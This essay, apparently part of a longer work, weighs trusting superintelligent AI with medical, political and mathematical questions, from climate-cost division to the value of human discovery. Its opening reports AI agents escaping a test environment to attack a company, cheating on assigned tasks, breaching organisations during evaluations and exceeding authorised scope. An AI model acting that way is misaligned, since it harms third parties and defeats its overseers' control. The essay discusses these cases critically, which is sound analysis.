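In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability left an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested beforehand, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim, citing OpenAI's report, add that most of the agents had already completed their assigned task by cheating. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

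These cases show that very capable systems can ignore limits their developers thought were secure. They don't show how often an AI working on a disease would exceed its authority. The OpenAI agents were supposed to be hacking something, and the company had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

They also weaken the argument from mathematics. Kang and Kim point out that the agents in July worked much like the system behind OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, since in both a model proposed candidates and a checker kept whatever worked. A brilliant proof is therefore little evidence that the system that produced it will respect limits.

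OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more reassuring, because the company found a problem in testing and acted on it before release. But the public had to trust the people at the company to test their own product and give up revenue when it failed.

### Holding human institutions to the same standard

Human checking has serious limits even in mathematics. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages with extensive computer calculations. Referees spent years on it but could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it, according to The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. In 2020, Fields Medal winner Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough, Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports.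 The proof turned out to be correct.

Experimental science has a worse record. When a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies in 2015, only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. In 2012, scientists from the drug company Amgen reported that they could confirm only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original was wrong, and neither set of studies was a random sample of science. But a regulator would be unlikely to approve an AI whose answers held up this rarely.

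Some human errors are deliberate. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. A journalist later showed that he had misreported his patients' histories and taken money from lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers. The journal took 12 years to retract the paper, and vaccination rates fell in the meantime.

Regulators can also end up serving the industries they oversee. In 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a label for the opioid OxyContin suggesting that the drug's slow release would reduce abuse, although there was no good evidence that it would. The official who oversaw the review later went to work for the manufacturer. Errors like these are most likely where somebody has a lot to gain, which may also be where they do the most harm.

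People exposed these failures because the journalist, the scientists who repeated the studies and the courts did not all depend on whoever had made the mistake. If a single superintelligence advised every government, there could be nobody independent enough to expose its mistakes. But an AI is in some ways easier to test than a regulator. Testers can give it the same case a thousand times and change one detail at a time, which they can't do with a regulator.

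To deserve trust with a drug, a superintelligence would have to do better than the companies and regulators people rely on now, in trials run by someone other than its developer, but it would not have to be perfect. Its record would justify much less trust in a climate plan that nobody can try out first or easily reverse, and the same is true of a panel of scientists.

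## Can questions of value and politics be handed over?

A climate plan that worked exactly as predicted would still leave governments arguing about who should pay. Suppose cutting emissions fast enough costs the world $1 trillion a year (an invented figure). Countries could divide the bill by current emissions, by total emissions since 1850, or by the size of their economies. The table applies these rules to three countries, using rounded shares for 2023 and counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry.

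| Country | By current emissions | By emissions since 1850 | By size of economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $130 billion | $240 billion | $260 billion |
| China | $320 billion | $150 billion | $170 billion |
| India | $80 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |

China pays more than twice as much as the United States under the first rule and less than the United States under the other two. The two governments could agree on every number in the table and still prefer different rules.

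### Problems without an agreed solution

*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) calls problems like this "wicked", meaning that people disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it. It calls a chess puzzle or an equation "tame" because everyone can recognise a solution.

Dividing the cost of emissions fits their description well. If a Chinese factory makes a television for a German family, either country could be held responsible for the emissions. The date to start counting from is also open to dispute. Counting only from 1990, by which time governments knew about the problem, puts China's total above the United States'. No later event can show that a division was correct the way a trial can show that a drug works.

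Rittel and Webber went further and said that there is no objective definition of equity, so social policies cannot be correct or false. That claim is too strong, or at least needs more argument. Nearly everyone would reject a division in which Bangladesh paid more than the United States, which is some evidence that certain answers are worse than others. Rittel and Webber also accepted that it can make sense to call a solution "optimal" once people impose severe qualifications. Choosing a column of the table is such a qualification. After governments have chosen one, an AI could work out the payments and look for the cheapest cuts. The dispute is over whether the AI should also choose the column.

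### What people would want if they knew more

The case for letting a superintelligence choose starts from the fact that people often choose badly by their own standards. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, wrongly guessing that the diamond is inside. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. If Fred knew the diamond was in box B, he would choose box B, and Yudkowsky calls this choice his "volition".

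Some disagreements about climate costs are probably like this. A voter may oppose paying for solar power in India because she thinks officials will steal the money. If she is wrong, an AI that knew both her and the facts could tell that she would support the payments if she knew the facts too.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do this for all of humanity. It would model what people would want if, in his words, "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had also grown up further together. It would then look for places where these improved wishes agree. He describes three things that make a wish less reliable as a guide:

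- "Spread" means that the AI cannot predict what somebody would want.
- "Muddle" means that the person's wishes conflict, as when a driver wants both cheap petrol and lower emissions and would complain about either policy.
- "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person as they are now.

This scheme counts how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. In the climate case, that 10% could be the people whose land is going under water. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, so it could more easily rule out making the poorest countries pay the most than choose between the columns. If people's wishes did not converge, the AI would leave the options open and wait for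 people to decide.

By the end of the essay, he had made some of these rules optional because he feared that requiring compromise would make his starting design too hard to replace. He meant the extrapolation only to find out what humanity wanted built, which might be something quite different.

The proposal works well for mistakes like Fred's, but it is less clear how it would handle the question of whether people owe anything for the coal their great-grandparents burned. Philosophers who have read the same arguments for decades still disagree about such debts. Nobody knows whether they would agree if they were wiser. If they wouldn't, the AI would hand the question back.

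Yudkowsky would not let people treat each other this way. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He makes an exception for an extremely powerful AI because granting a foolish wish could be fatal. Overruling a country about its share of a bill looks much more like the politician's case than like the fatal wish.

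### Telling an AI to find the right values

Bostrom's 2014 book treats this proposal as one example of a broader approach, indirect normativity. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* defines the approach as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Developers would describe a way to find a theory of fairness, without having to write one down, and leave the search to the AI. Bostrom thinks people should defer to a superintelligence wherever feasible because he expects it to be right more often than they are.

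He considers telling the AI to do what is morally right. The AI would then choose the fairest column even if nobody had worked out which one that was. But the morally right action might be one that people would hate, and if there are no moral facts, the AI would have nothing to find. Under a milder version, the AI would rule out whatever is morally impermissible and then follow people's extrapolated wishes among the remaining options.

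Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, questions whether such a search always has something to find. He imagines humans who serve ants and have set up a council to decide what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council accelerates some ants to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Ants that could form a view about this would have to be very different from real ants, so the real ones may have no preference to discover. If the council instead decided to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting mainly on its own idea of what is good for them.

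Conitzer thinks people could be more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligence if there are moral facts, since it might discover them. He adds that even then, the right thing might be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard.

The analogy is weaker for climate costs, because people already understand the options in the table. It would be stronger if the AI proposed replacing countries and money with an arrangement nobody could understand.

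### An election that nobody holds

Heidari and Mohseni object to letting an AI set the priorities of science, even if it knew people's values perfectly. They compare the decision to an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the outcome gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The philosopher David Estlund makes a similar point about experts who claim a right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

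Elections also do things that a prediction of the result can't. Losers have a reason to accept the result, since they had their chance and will get another. Voters also change their minds as they argue during a campaign. If an AI predicts the result and nobody plans to hold the election, people never have the months of argument that would have formed the opinions it predicts.

One reply is that most important decisions aren't made the way elections are. In November 2024, governments met in Baku, Azerbaijan, to agree on climate finance for poorer countries, which had asked for about $1.3 trillion a year. Richer countries agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. The chair declared the deal adopted before India's delegate could object, and the delegate then called it "an optical illusion". No citizens had voted on the deal, and some of the governments taking part had never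 won a free election.

Heidari and Mohseni answer a similar complaint about science by saying that bad decision-making is a reason to include more people rather than replace them. They accept that full deliberation is demanding and would reserve it for the weightiest decisions. People could delegate many of the rest if they set the standards, adopted proposals only for reasons they could state, and kept real authority to reject them. In exceptional emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers skip understanding a result, but only after a democratic decision to allow it, and people would still have to choose the goals.

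This answer is only partly convincing for Baku. An AI's announcement there would have replaced a bargain among officials, which would have taken away less democratic authority than replacing an election. Making the talks more inclusive could also take decades, and flooded farmers can't wait that long. But governments could ask an AI for a proposal and then put it to their parliaments or voters, which would keep most of the benefit of the AI's work.

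Skipping the vote would make a difference only if people would reject the AI's proposal after hearing its reasons. They might be wrong to reject it, but they would have to pay for it, and a division of the costs that they think is unjust is unlikely to last. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice.

### Acting on a verdict one does not grasp

Suppose a finance minister accepts an AI's verdict that her country owes 12% of the bill, although she cannot see why. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many of them find it stranger than accepting a doctor's diagnosis.

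In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a reliable friend tells her so. Hills allows that Eleanor may know this, but Eleanor doesn't grasp the reasons, which she would need to judge new cases for herself. Hills also thinks that a right action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.

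David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that when a mistake would wrong other people, a person should do whatever makes the mistake least likely, which sometimes means deferring to a better judge. On this view, a minister who insisted on working everything out for herself would put flood victims at risk for the sake of her own moral achievement.

Enoch seems right that the money matters more than the minister's moral worth. But part of her job is to explain the payment to taxpayers and to change it if a large country withdraws from the deal, and she can't do either if all she has is the figure of 12%. The AI could give her its reasons, but if they convinced her, she would be taking advice rather than deferring.

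She would also need evidence that the AI is a better judge than she is. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that people can check a weather forecaster against the weather but have no comparable independent check on a supposed moral expert. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. Such ratings are a poor substitute for an independent check, because a persuasive adviser with bad values might score just as well.

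### The long reflection

People could instead try to do the extrapolation themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from destruction and then spend a long period working out what future would be best, before doing anything irreversible. William MacAskill supports a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). This "long reflection" has much the same purpose as Yudkowsky's proposal, but living people would do the arguing, so they would hold the conclusions themselves and know how they had reached them.

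The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. He argued that a government strong enough to enforce the pause might never give up its power, a concern much like Bostrom's about a worldwide halt to AI. MacAskill has become more doubtful that reflection would lead people to the same answer. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse look to bargains between people with different values as another route to a good future.

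A long reflection makes more sense for decisions that nobody can undo, such as how to settle other planets. It would not help with next year's climate payments. Governments can revise how they divide the costs, as they already revise their Paris Agreement pledges every five years, and a country that has paid too little can make up the difference later. Emissions are much harder to reverse, which is a good reason to accept a rough division now and argue about fairness while countries make the cuts.

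### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also help people reach a decision without making it for them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions are those that free and equal people could accept after discussion.

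Each member of a small group, typically five people, wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and showed the group the winning statement. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it using their criticisms.

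People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the team found similar effects in an online citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to reflect the UK population. The wording of the revised statements also suggested that the system had incorporated minority views.

These effects are real but small. A preference of 56% is close to an even split, and the human mediators in that comparison were other participants rather than professionals. The system did not check facts. Group members never spoke to each other, so nobody had to defend a policy to a person who would lose from it. Participants also gave up nothing by agreeing, and vague statements are easy to agree with. "Every country should pay its fair share" would probably do very well in such an experiment without changing what any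 country pays.

A larger trial took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents of the area proposed about 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes on them, while AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. More than half of the ideas won at least 80% agreement. But residents chose whether to take part, and there was no comparison group. As in the earlier experiments, participants did not have to divide a cost they would have to pay.

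### When the solver has an owner

Google built the AI in both trials, and the owner of an AI mediator may be able to bias the result. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said it had not intended this, and it changed Grok's instructions. Users caught the problem because Grok displayed its searches, but a government relying on a private system might not be able to see what that system searches for.

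A biased system could also be hard to resist. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how AI models persuade people on political issues, using nearly 77,000 participants. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

AI companies would have a stake in decisions about climate costs, because their data centres use a lot of electricity. A rule that charged for current emissions could easily raise their bills.

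Yudkowsky admits that even well-meaning programmers would have a large influence, because they would have to give the AI its first definition of what people want, and different definitions might lead to different outcomes. As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome. He worries that such a judge might veto moral progress, since many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. Somebody would also have to appoint the judge, and the company that owned the AI would be a poor choice for that.

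Heidari and Mohseni argue that if a few companies supply the AI that science depends on, their design choices will influence research less visibly, by making some questions easier to study than others. They recommend publicly governed or open models for scientific use.

Public control would reduce the influence of shareholders but not of governments, and the two countries that would pay most under every column of the table are also the two leading AI powers. For climate talks, it might be safer for each side to bring its own AI and publish the instructions it gave that AI. One system could then check another's proposal for bias, although they might share some errors.

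### What the public wants

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 randomly recruited American adults about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were "more concerned than excited" and 10% were more excited than concerned. About two-thirds thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, but around 60% wanted it to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country.

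Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It reported that 64% thought people should never develop such AI or should wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The 64% includes both people who would never accept superintelligence and people who would accept a safe one, so it shows strong support for waiting but not for a permanent ban.

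Older results from Europe point the other way on government. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favoured reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an algorithm. Respondents may have liked the idea of fewer politicians more than the idea of an algorithm in parliament.

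## Is a discovery worth less if people did not make it?

In 1778, during a dispute about the Gospels, the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God offering him a choice between the whole truth, held in his right hand, and only the drive to search for it, held in his left, on the condition that Lessing would always get it wrong. Lessing wrote that he would humbly choose the left hand, because searching for the truth develops a person's powers, while possessing it makes people calm, lazy and proud.

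Hardly anyone would make that choice if the truth were a cure for a disease, since a doctor who was always wrong would never help a patient. The choice is more tempting when the truth is a theorem that nobody urgently needs. People deciding whether to use AI also have better options than Lessing's God offered. They can have some answers now, or keep searching with a reasonable chance of finding those answers themselves later. Whether waiting could be worthwhile depends on what people lose when an AI finds the answers first.

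### What a discoverer gets

Someone who makes a discovery usually gets the experience of finding out, an achievement, the distinction of being first, and a share in something humanity has done. But a person can get some of these without the others.

A person can have the experience of discovering something that others already know. In Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*, a columnist remembers being certain, as a schoolchild, that nobody could make four equilateral triangles from six matchsticks, then realising on the way to school the next day that the matches could form a pyramid. Many people had already solved the puzzle, but that didn't lessen the experience. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if it is new to humanity. Kureha (2023), in *Implications of Automating Science*,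 applies this distinction to research and classes scientific creativity as historical.

For many researchers, being first adds something. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Arpan Sadhukhan writes that he enjoys discovering ideas that others already know, but feels an additional happiness when an idea seems to be missing from the literature. He has used substantial AI help in a few of his papers and says that the experience is different. (He also used ChatGPT to help draft the essay.)

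Someone can achieve something without getting much recognition for it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis says that his best theorem is one he never wrote down. The idea came to him one morning in Lausanne, just before his last invited talk. He only had time to add it as an informal remark at the bottom of a slide, and he never published a proof.

The idea that humanity has done something is harder to define. Most people who were proud of the 1969 Moon landing had played no part in it, but they would presumably have felt differently if aliens had carried Neil Armstrong there. Similarly, if aliens sent humanity a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, humanity would have the theorem but would not have proved it.

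### Effort and competence

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes a result. On her view, a process is difficult if it takes enough intense effort, and a person causes the result competently if they have enough justified true beliefs about how their activity produces it. Suppose a chemist works on a drug for ten exhausting years but finds it only because a bottle happens to tip into the wrong flask. She has made the effort, but she hasn't competently caused the result.

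Bradford thinks achievements are valuable largely because they exercise the human capacities for reason and will, which is close to Lessing's reason for choosing the search. Climbing a mountain can therefore be a great achievement even though reaching the top has no practical use.

One awkward consequence is that a genius who proves a theorem easily seems to achieve less than a plodder who needs ten years. Thomas Hurka's *Games and the Good* (2006) handles this case better. Hurka also values difficult activities, but he puts more weight on their complexity, meaning how many intermediate goals a person must reach and how those goals fit together. A genius who effortlessly plans a fifty-step argument is still doing something complex.

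Hurka draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but the rules of golf require hitting it with a club. If overcoming unnecessary obstacles can be valuable, then proving a theorem by hand can be valuable even when an AI could do it.

### The experience machine

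In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He expected people to refuse to plug in, partly because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. On this view, a mathematician who wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not get what she wants from a machine that only made her believe she had proved it.

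Some of the reluctance may just be attachment to the life people already have. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. In some versions of the story, about half chose to stay.

The experience machine is also a poor analogy for an AI that proves theorems, because the theorems are real. Nozick briefly mentions a closer analogy, a "result machine" that would produce in the world whatever results a person would have produced. He found it disturbing that machines like this would live people's lives for them. Most people probably wouldn't want a result machine to do everything for them, but they might still use it once to cure a sick child. Nozick's examples are good evidence that people value doing things themselves, but they don't show that this matters more than the results.

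### Three people and one theorem

Suppose Ana proves a theorem without help, Ben steers an AI to a proof of it, and Carla asks an oracle whether it is true and reads the answer "yes".

| | Ana, unaided | Ben, steering an AI | Carla, asking an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Fully | Partly | Hardly at all |
| Achievement | Proving the theorem | Directing the search | None |
| Being first | Only if no one else got there earlier | Shared with the AI | No |
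| Humanity's having done it | Yes | Partly | Doubtful |

Carla's case is the easiest. She now knows something, but asking was neither difficult nor complex. In Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, the mathematician Emily Riehl says an oracle that only sorted true theorems from false ones would not satisfy mathematicians. Carla would know more if the oracle also explained its answer, but she still wouldn't have discovered the answer herself.

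Ben's position is roughly that of Levent Alpöge, who steered Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. That took expertise, and Alpöge had reasons to think his approach would work, so he meets Bradford's test for an achievement. But he can't have known beforehand how Claude's many surprising steps would lead to a proof, and many of the intermediate goals that Hurka's measure counts were Claude's. His achievement seems closer to running a laboratory than to doing every experiment himself.

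AI may also reduce the effort a discovery takes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that mathematicians were using AI to do in a day what would once have taken weeks or months. Bradford's account implies that Ben achieves less if he needs only a day, unless he uses the time he saved to attempt something harder.

The nearest real case to Ana is Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote his long draft on the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Understanding AI reports that he had shared the draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and that Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it hours afterwards. If Masullo can fill the gaps, he will have missed being first to a complete proof but kept almost everything else, since Claude finishing sooner didn't make his work any easier. If he can't, he will still have had the search, which is all Lessing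 asked for, but not the achievement.

Whether humanity proved the theorem in Ben's case depends on how we regard the AI. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns how many colours a map needs. Some mathematicians disliked the proof, but few would deny that humanity produced it. Claude did much more of the thinking than that computer did. But people built Claude and trained it on centuries of human mathematics, so its proof is much less foreign than one sent by aliens would be.

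### The case for human discovery

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, argues against automating science in *Please, don't automate science!* (2025). At a panel on replacing people at every stage of research, he told the speakers that what they were doing was evil. He said the room was full of mostly young researchers who loved their work, and the speakers wanted to take away a key source of meaning in their lives. One panellist asked whether he would put the joy of doing science above a cure for cancer. Togelius replied that people would eventually cure cancer anyway, and that curing it faster would not justify never being able to do science again.

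By the end of 2026, his worry had become less hypothetical. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint describes a doctoral student in mathematics who wrote of a "spiritual crisis" because mathematicians were becoming spectators. The Fields Medal winner Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 problems from his area among those OpenAI claimed to have solved or advanced in October. He said he had cried and woken his daughter.

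Revue21's *Maths et IA* attributes these reactions to some wounded pride but also to a fear that mathematics will never again be the subject these people fell in love with as children. It retells a story that Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, published in September 2026, two months before the real proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In the story, set in 2035, his fictional department does little except decipher texts written by AI, and a tired professor learns that the hypothesis has been proved.

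The distress is real, but on its own it is only an argument for protecting a small profession from a machine, and many other workers could make the same argument. The philosopher Brandon Boesch takes a wider view in *More-than-human science*. He asks readers to imagine that AI takes over science completely, works far faster and better than people, and perhaps learns things no human brain can understand. According to Morningside University's *Dr. Brandon Boesch Publishes Essay on AI in Science in Aeon Magazine*, he thinks science is valuable because it makes people think and ask questions, and that developing these abilities is a human good.

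This argument applies to a student repeating a famous experiment as much as to a Nobel Prize winner. That makes it more general than Togelius's argument, but also a weaker objection to AI, because an AI's discovery doesn't stop the student from thinking. Boesch seems to accept this. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter reports Boesch's view that human curiosity would survive superhuman AI and that people would continue a parallel science of their own. On this view, the real harm would come if people stopped trying to work things out for themselves.

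The mathematician Eugenia Cheng compares the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis to taking a helicopter up Everest. The passenger reaches the same place as a climber but hasn't climbed the mountain. This illustrates Bradford and Hurka's point well, though the history of Everest is more encouraging than the comparison suggests. A pilot landed a helicopter on the summit in 2005, and hundreds of people still climb the mountain every year. A helicopter also seems better than climbing when the aim is to save someone who is dying near the top.

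The science writer Ananyo Bhattacharya is more pessimistic about who will work on a problem after an AI has solved it. He argues that all the prestige comes from being first, and that once somebody has proved a result, grants and students go to other problems. That overstates what has happened in the past. Mathematicians first proved the prime number theorem, a basic result about how common primes are, in 1896. In 1949, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found elementary proofs of it, and Selberg won a Fields Medal the next year partly for this work. The first Polymath project also looked for a new proof of an old theorem. But those new proofs were the first of their kind, and an AI could find such proofs too.

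Automation can also improve a researcher's life. Kureha notes that young biologists spend long hours on dull tasks such as cleaning pipettes, and quotes the makers of Adam, a robot scientist, who wanted to free people to make "high-level creative leaps". Automating dull tasks doesn't deprive anyone of an important achievement, but in mathematics AI has taken over some of the creative leaps.

### Does it matter that someone else knows?

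Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Joy in Discovery* (2008) retells a story about a physicist walking with his girlfriend, who says how beautifully the stars shine. He replies that he is the only man in the world who knows why they shine. Yudkowsky accepts that being first is thrilling, but he objects to what he calls the "exclusivity clause" and asks why a discovery should be worth less just because someone else already knows the answer. The physicist would have understood the stars equally well if an astronomer in another galaxy had worked it out a million years earlier.

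Yudkowsky suggests that much of the thrill of discovery comes from the struggle. People seldom spend years on a problem when they can look up the answer, so the problems they struggle with most tend to be the unsolved ones. If this is right, AI threatens the joy of discovery mainly by making answers easy to look up. A reader commenting at Asimov Press distinguishes "eureka", an insight people can pass on to others, from "fiero", a triumph they have to earn. An AI that explains its results well could give people plenty of eureka moments, but not fiero.

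But not everyone who wants to be first is after exclusivity. Sadhukhan likes to think that his work adds something, however modest, to what people know, and rediscovering what an AI has already published adds much less. Yudkowsky's argument in *Joy in Discovery* is persuasive about the joy of discovery, but it doesn't make up for this smaller contribution. He does have some sympathy with this kind of concern. In *Amputation of Destiny*, another essay from 2008, he criticises a fictional utopia run by kindly superintelligences because people are no longer its main characters.

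Another reply, from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, is that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He says he might spend a day trying to get better at a video game without caring that somebody else is far better at it.

That is true of hobbies, but in a profession, being second best is tolerable partly because the best people are busy. An average heart surgeon is useful because the best one can't operate on everybody. If an AI could run in as many copies as needed, the average surgeon might not be useful at all. Amodei acknowledges that people can still contribute today even when others are better, but his comparison is little comfort to someone who wanted to be needed.

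### Chess after the machines won

Chess is the usual example of an activity that people kept doing after machines surpassed them. The best players have had no chance against the best programs for many years. Carter notes that the World Computer Chess Championship ended in 2024 because its organisers saw no research value in making the programs stronger. Yet the website Chess.com had more than 100 million members by the end of 2022, and top grandmasters are now stronger than any earlier generation. Richard Borcherds, a Fields Medal winner who admits that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does, expects people to keep doing mathematics as they have kept playing chess.

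Another reader of Carter's essay explains why this is possible. The goal in a game of chess is to win, but this reader plays mostly to have fun, learn and enjoy the company, and a stronger program doesn't interfere with any of those.

Losing to a machine made Go worth less to at least one great player. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He explained that even if he became number one again, there was an entity he could not defeat.

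Mathematics also differs from chess in ways that make the comparison less reassuring. People can always play a new game of chess, however many a program has won, but a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. Chess tournaments ban computer help, and fans pay to watch people compete. Universities employ mathematicians to produce new results as well as to teach, and a large audience seems unlikely to pay to watch somebody prove an old theorem again. Mathematics might survive as chess has, with millions of amateurs and a small number of paid professionals, and still employ far fewer people than it does now.

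In The Intrinsic Perspective's *On the day the Riemann hypothesis fell to AI*, a father describes dropping the twenty minutes of arithmetic he used to do with his five-year-old son most days. One reader replied that this was like giving up swimming because submarines exist. The reader seems right, because calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, and the Riemann proof gives a child no new reason to stop learning it.

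### The patient

A patient with cancer cares far more about getting a cure than about who found it. In the example of a cure that AI finds forty-five years sooner, 4.5 million more people die if the disease is left to human researchers. If 10,000 researchers spent their careers on the disease in the meantime, that would be 450 deaths for each researcher who had the chance to contribute, and a life of discovery, however good, isn't worth that many deaths.

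There is also something wrong with wanting a disease to go uncured until human researchers can cure it. A firefighter who loves her job would still be a bad firefighter if she hoped a fire would keep burning until her shift began. Medical research is meaningful mainly because patients matter, so making them wait can't make it more meaningful.

Togelius would answer that he was talking about people never being able to do science again, not about a single disease. That loss would affect every later generation, so it is much greater and harder to weigh against a cure. But using AI to cure one disease doesn't require people to give up all of science. They could delegate cancer research and continue to do number theory. Togelius is also confident that people will cure cancer eventually, but that doesn't help those who will die of it first.

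### Purpose when effort is no longer needed

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) goes further and imagines a future in which technology has solved every practical problem. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy, since people could still fill their time with leisure. Deep redundancy would take away the point of much leisure too. Someone who jogs to stay healthy would have no reason to jog if a pill had the same effect.

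Bostrom thinks life in such a world could still be extremely good, with great pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people do for their own sake. Purpose is harder to keep, because a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily. One of his suggestions is artificial purpose, in which people take on goals that require their own effort. Suits had a similar idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978). In his utopia, a scientist can look up any answer but prefers to work it out, as people do with crosswords.

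People already take some unnecessary obstacles very seriously. In 1978, 25 years after the first ascent of Everest, Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler became the first people to climb it without bottled oxygen. They chose to leave the oxygen behind, which made the climb harder but also made a new achievement possible. Mathematicians could do something similar by looking for a proof without AI, or one short enough to fit on a page.

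Bostrom also points to goals that a person has to achieve themselves, because other people or traditions give them a particular role. If two friends promise to prove a theorem together without help, an AI can't keep the promise for them.

These purposes could replace most of what a pure mathematician gets from research. They would be less useful to someone who became a doctor to save lives. A doctor who insisted on treating patients to feel useful, when an AI could treat them better, would be putting that feeling ahead of their health.

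### Can discoveries run out?

*Joy in Discovery* opens with a remark by the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who called Newton the most fortunate of geniuses because there is only one system of the world to discover. Every major discovery leaves one fewer for other people to make. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Terence Tao makes a similar complaint about the Riemann proof, comparing it to "strip-mining the landscape", which yields all the fruits but leaves the land barren.

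Others think the supply of hard questions is endless. Hamid, in *Science with ASI*, argues that any being, however intelligent, will always have questions it can't easily answer, though he admits he can't prove it. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, gives a more definite reason, which he calls computational irreducibility. Even a very intelligent AI can't predict what some systems will do without doing about as much computation as the systems themselves do.

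History is also evidence against the view that discovery is nearly over. Walker, in *The Death Of The Scientist*, observes that people in every age have been confident they finally understood reality at its most basic level. In 1894, the physicist Albert Michelson said it seemed probable that most of the great underlying principles of physics were firmly established. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year, and relativity and quantum theory soon followed.

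But an endless supply of questions doesn't guarantee a supply of good ones. The digits of π never end, but hardly anyone would want to spend a career finding the next one. Some of the remaining questions may also be too hard for people. So people could run out of important discoveries that they are able to make. In its October manuscripts alone, OpenAI claimed solutions or progress on 372 families of problems, so AI can use up those discoveries much faster than mathematicians do.

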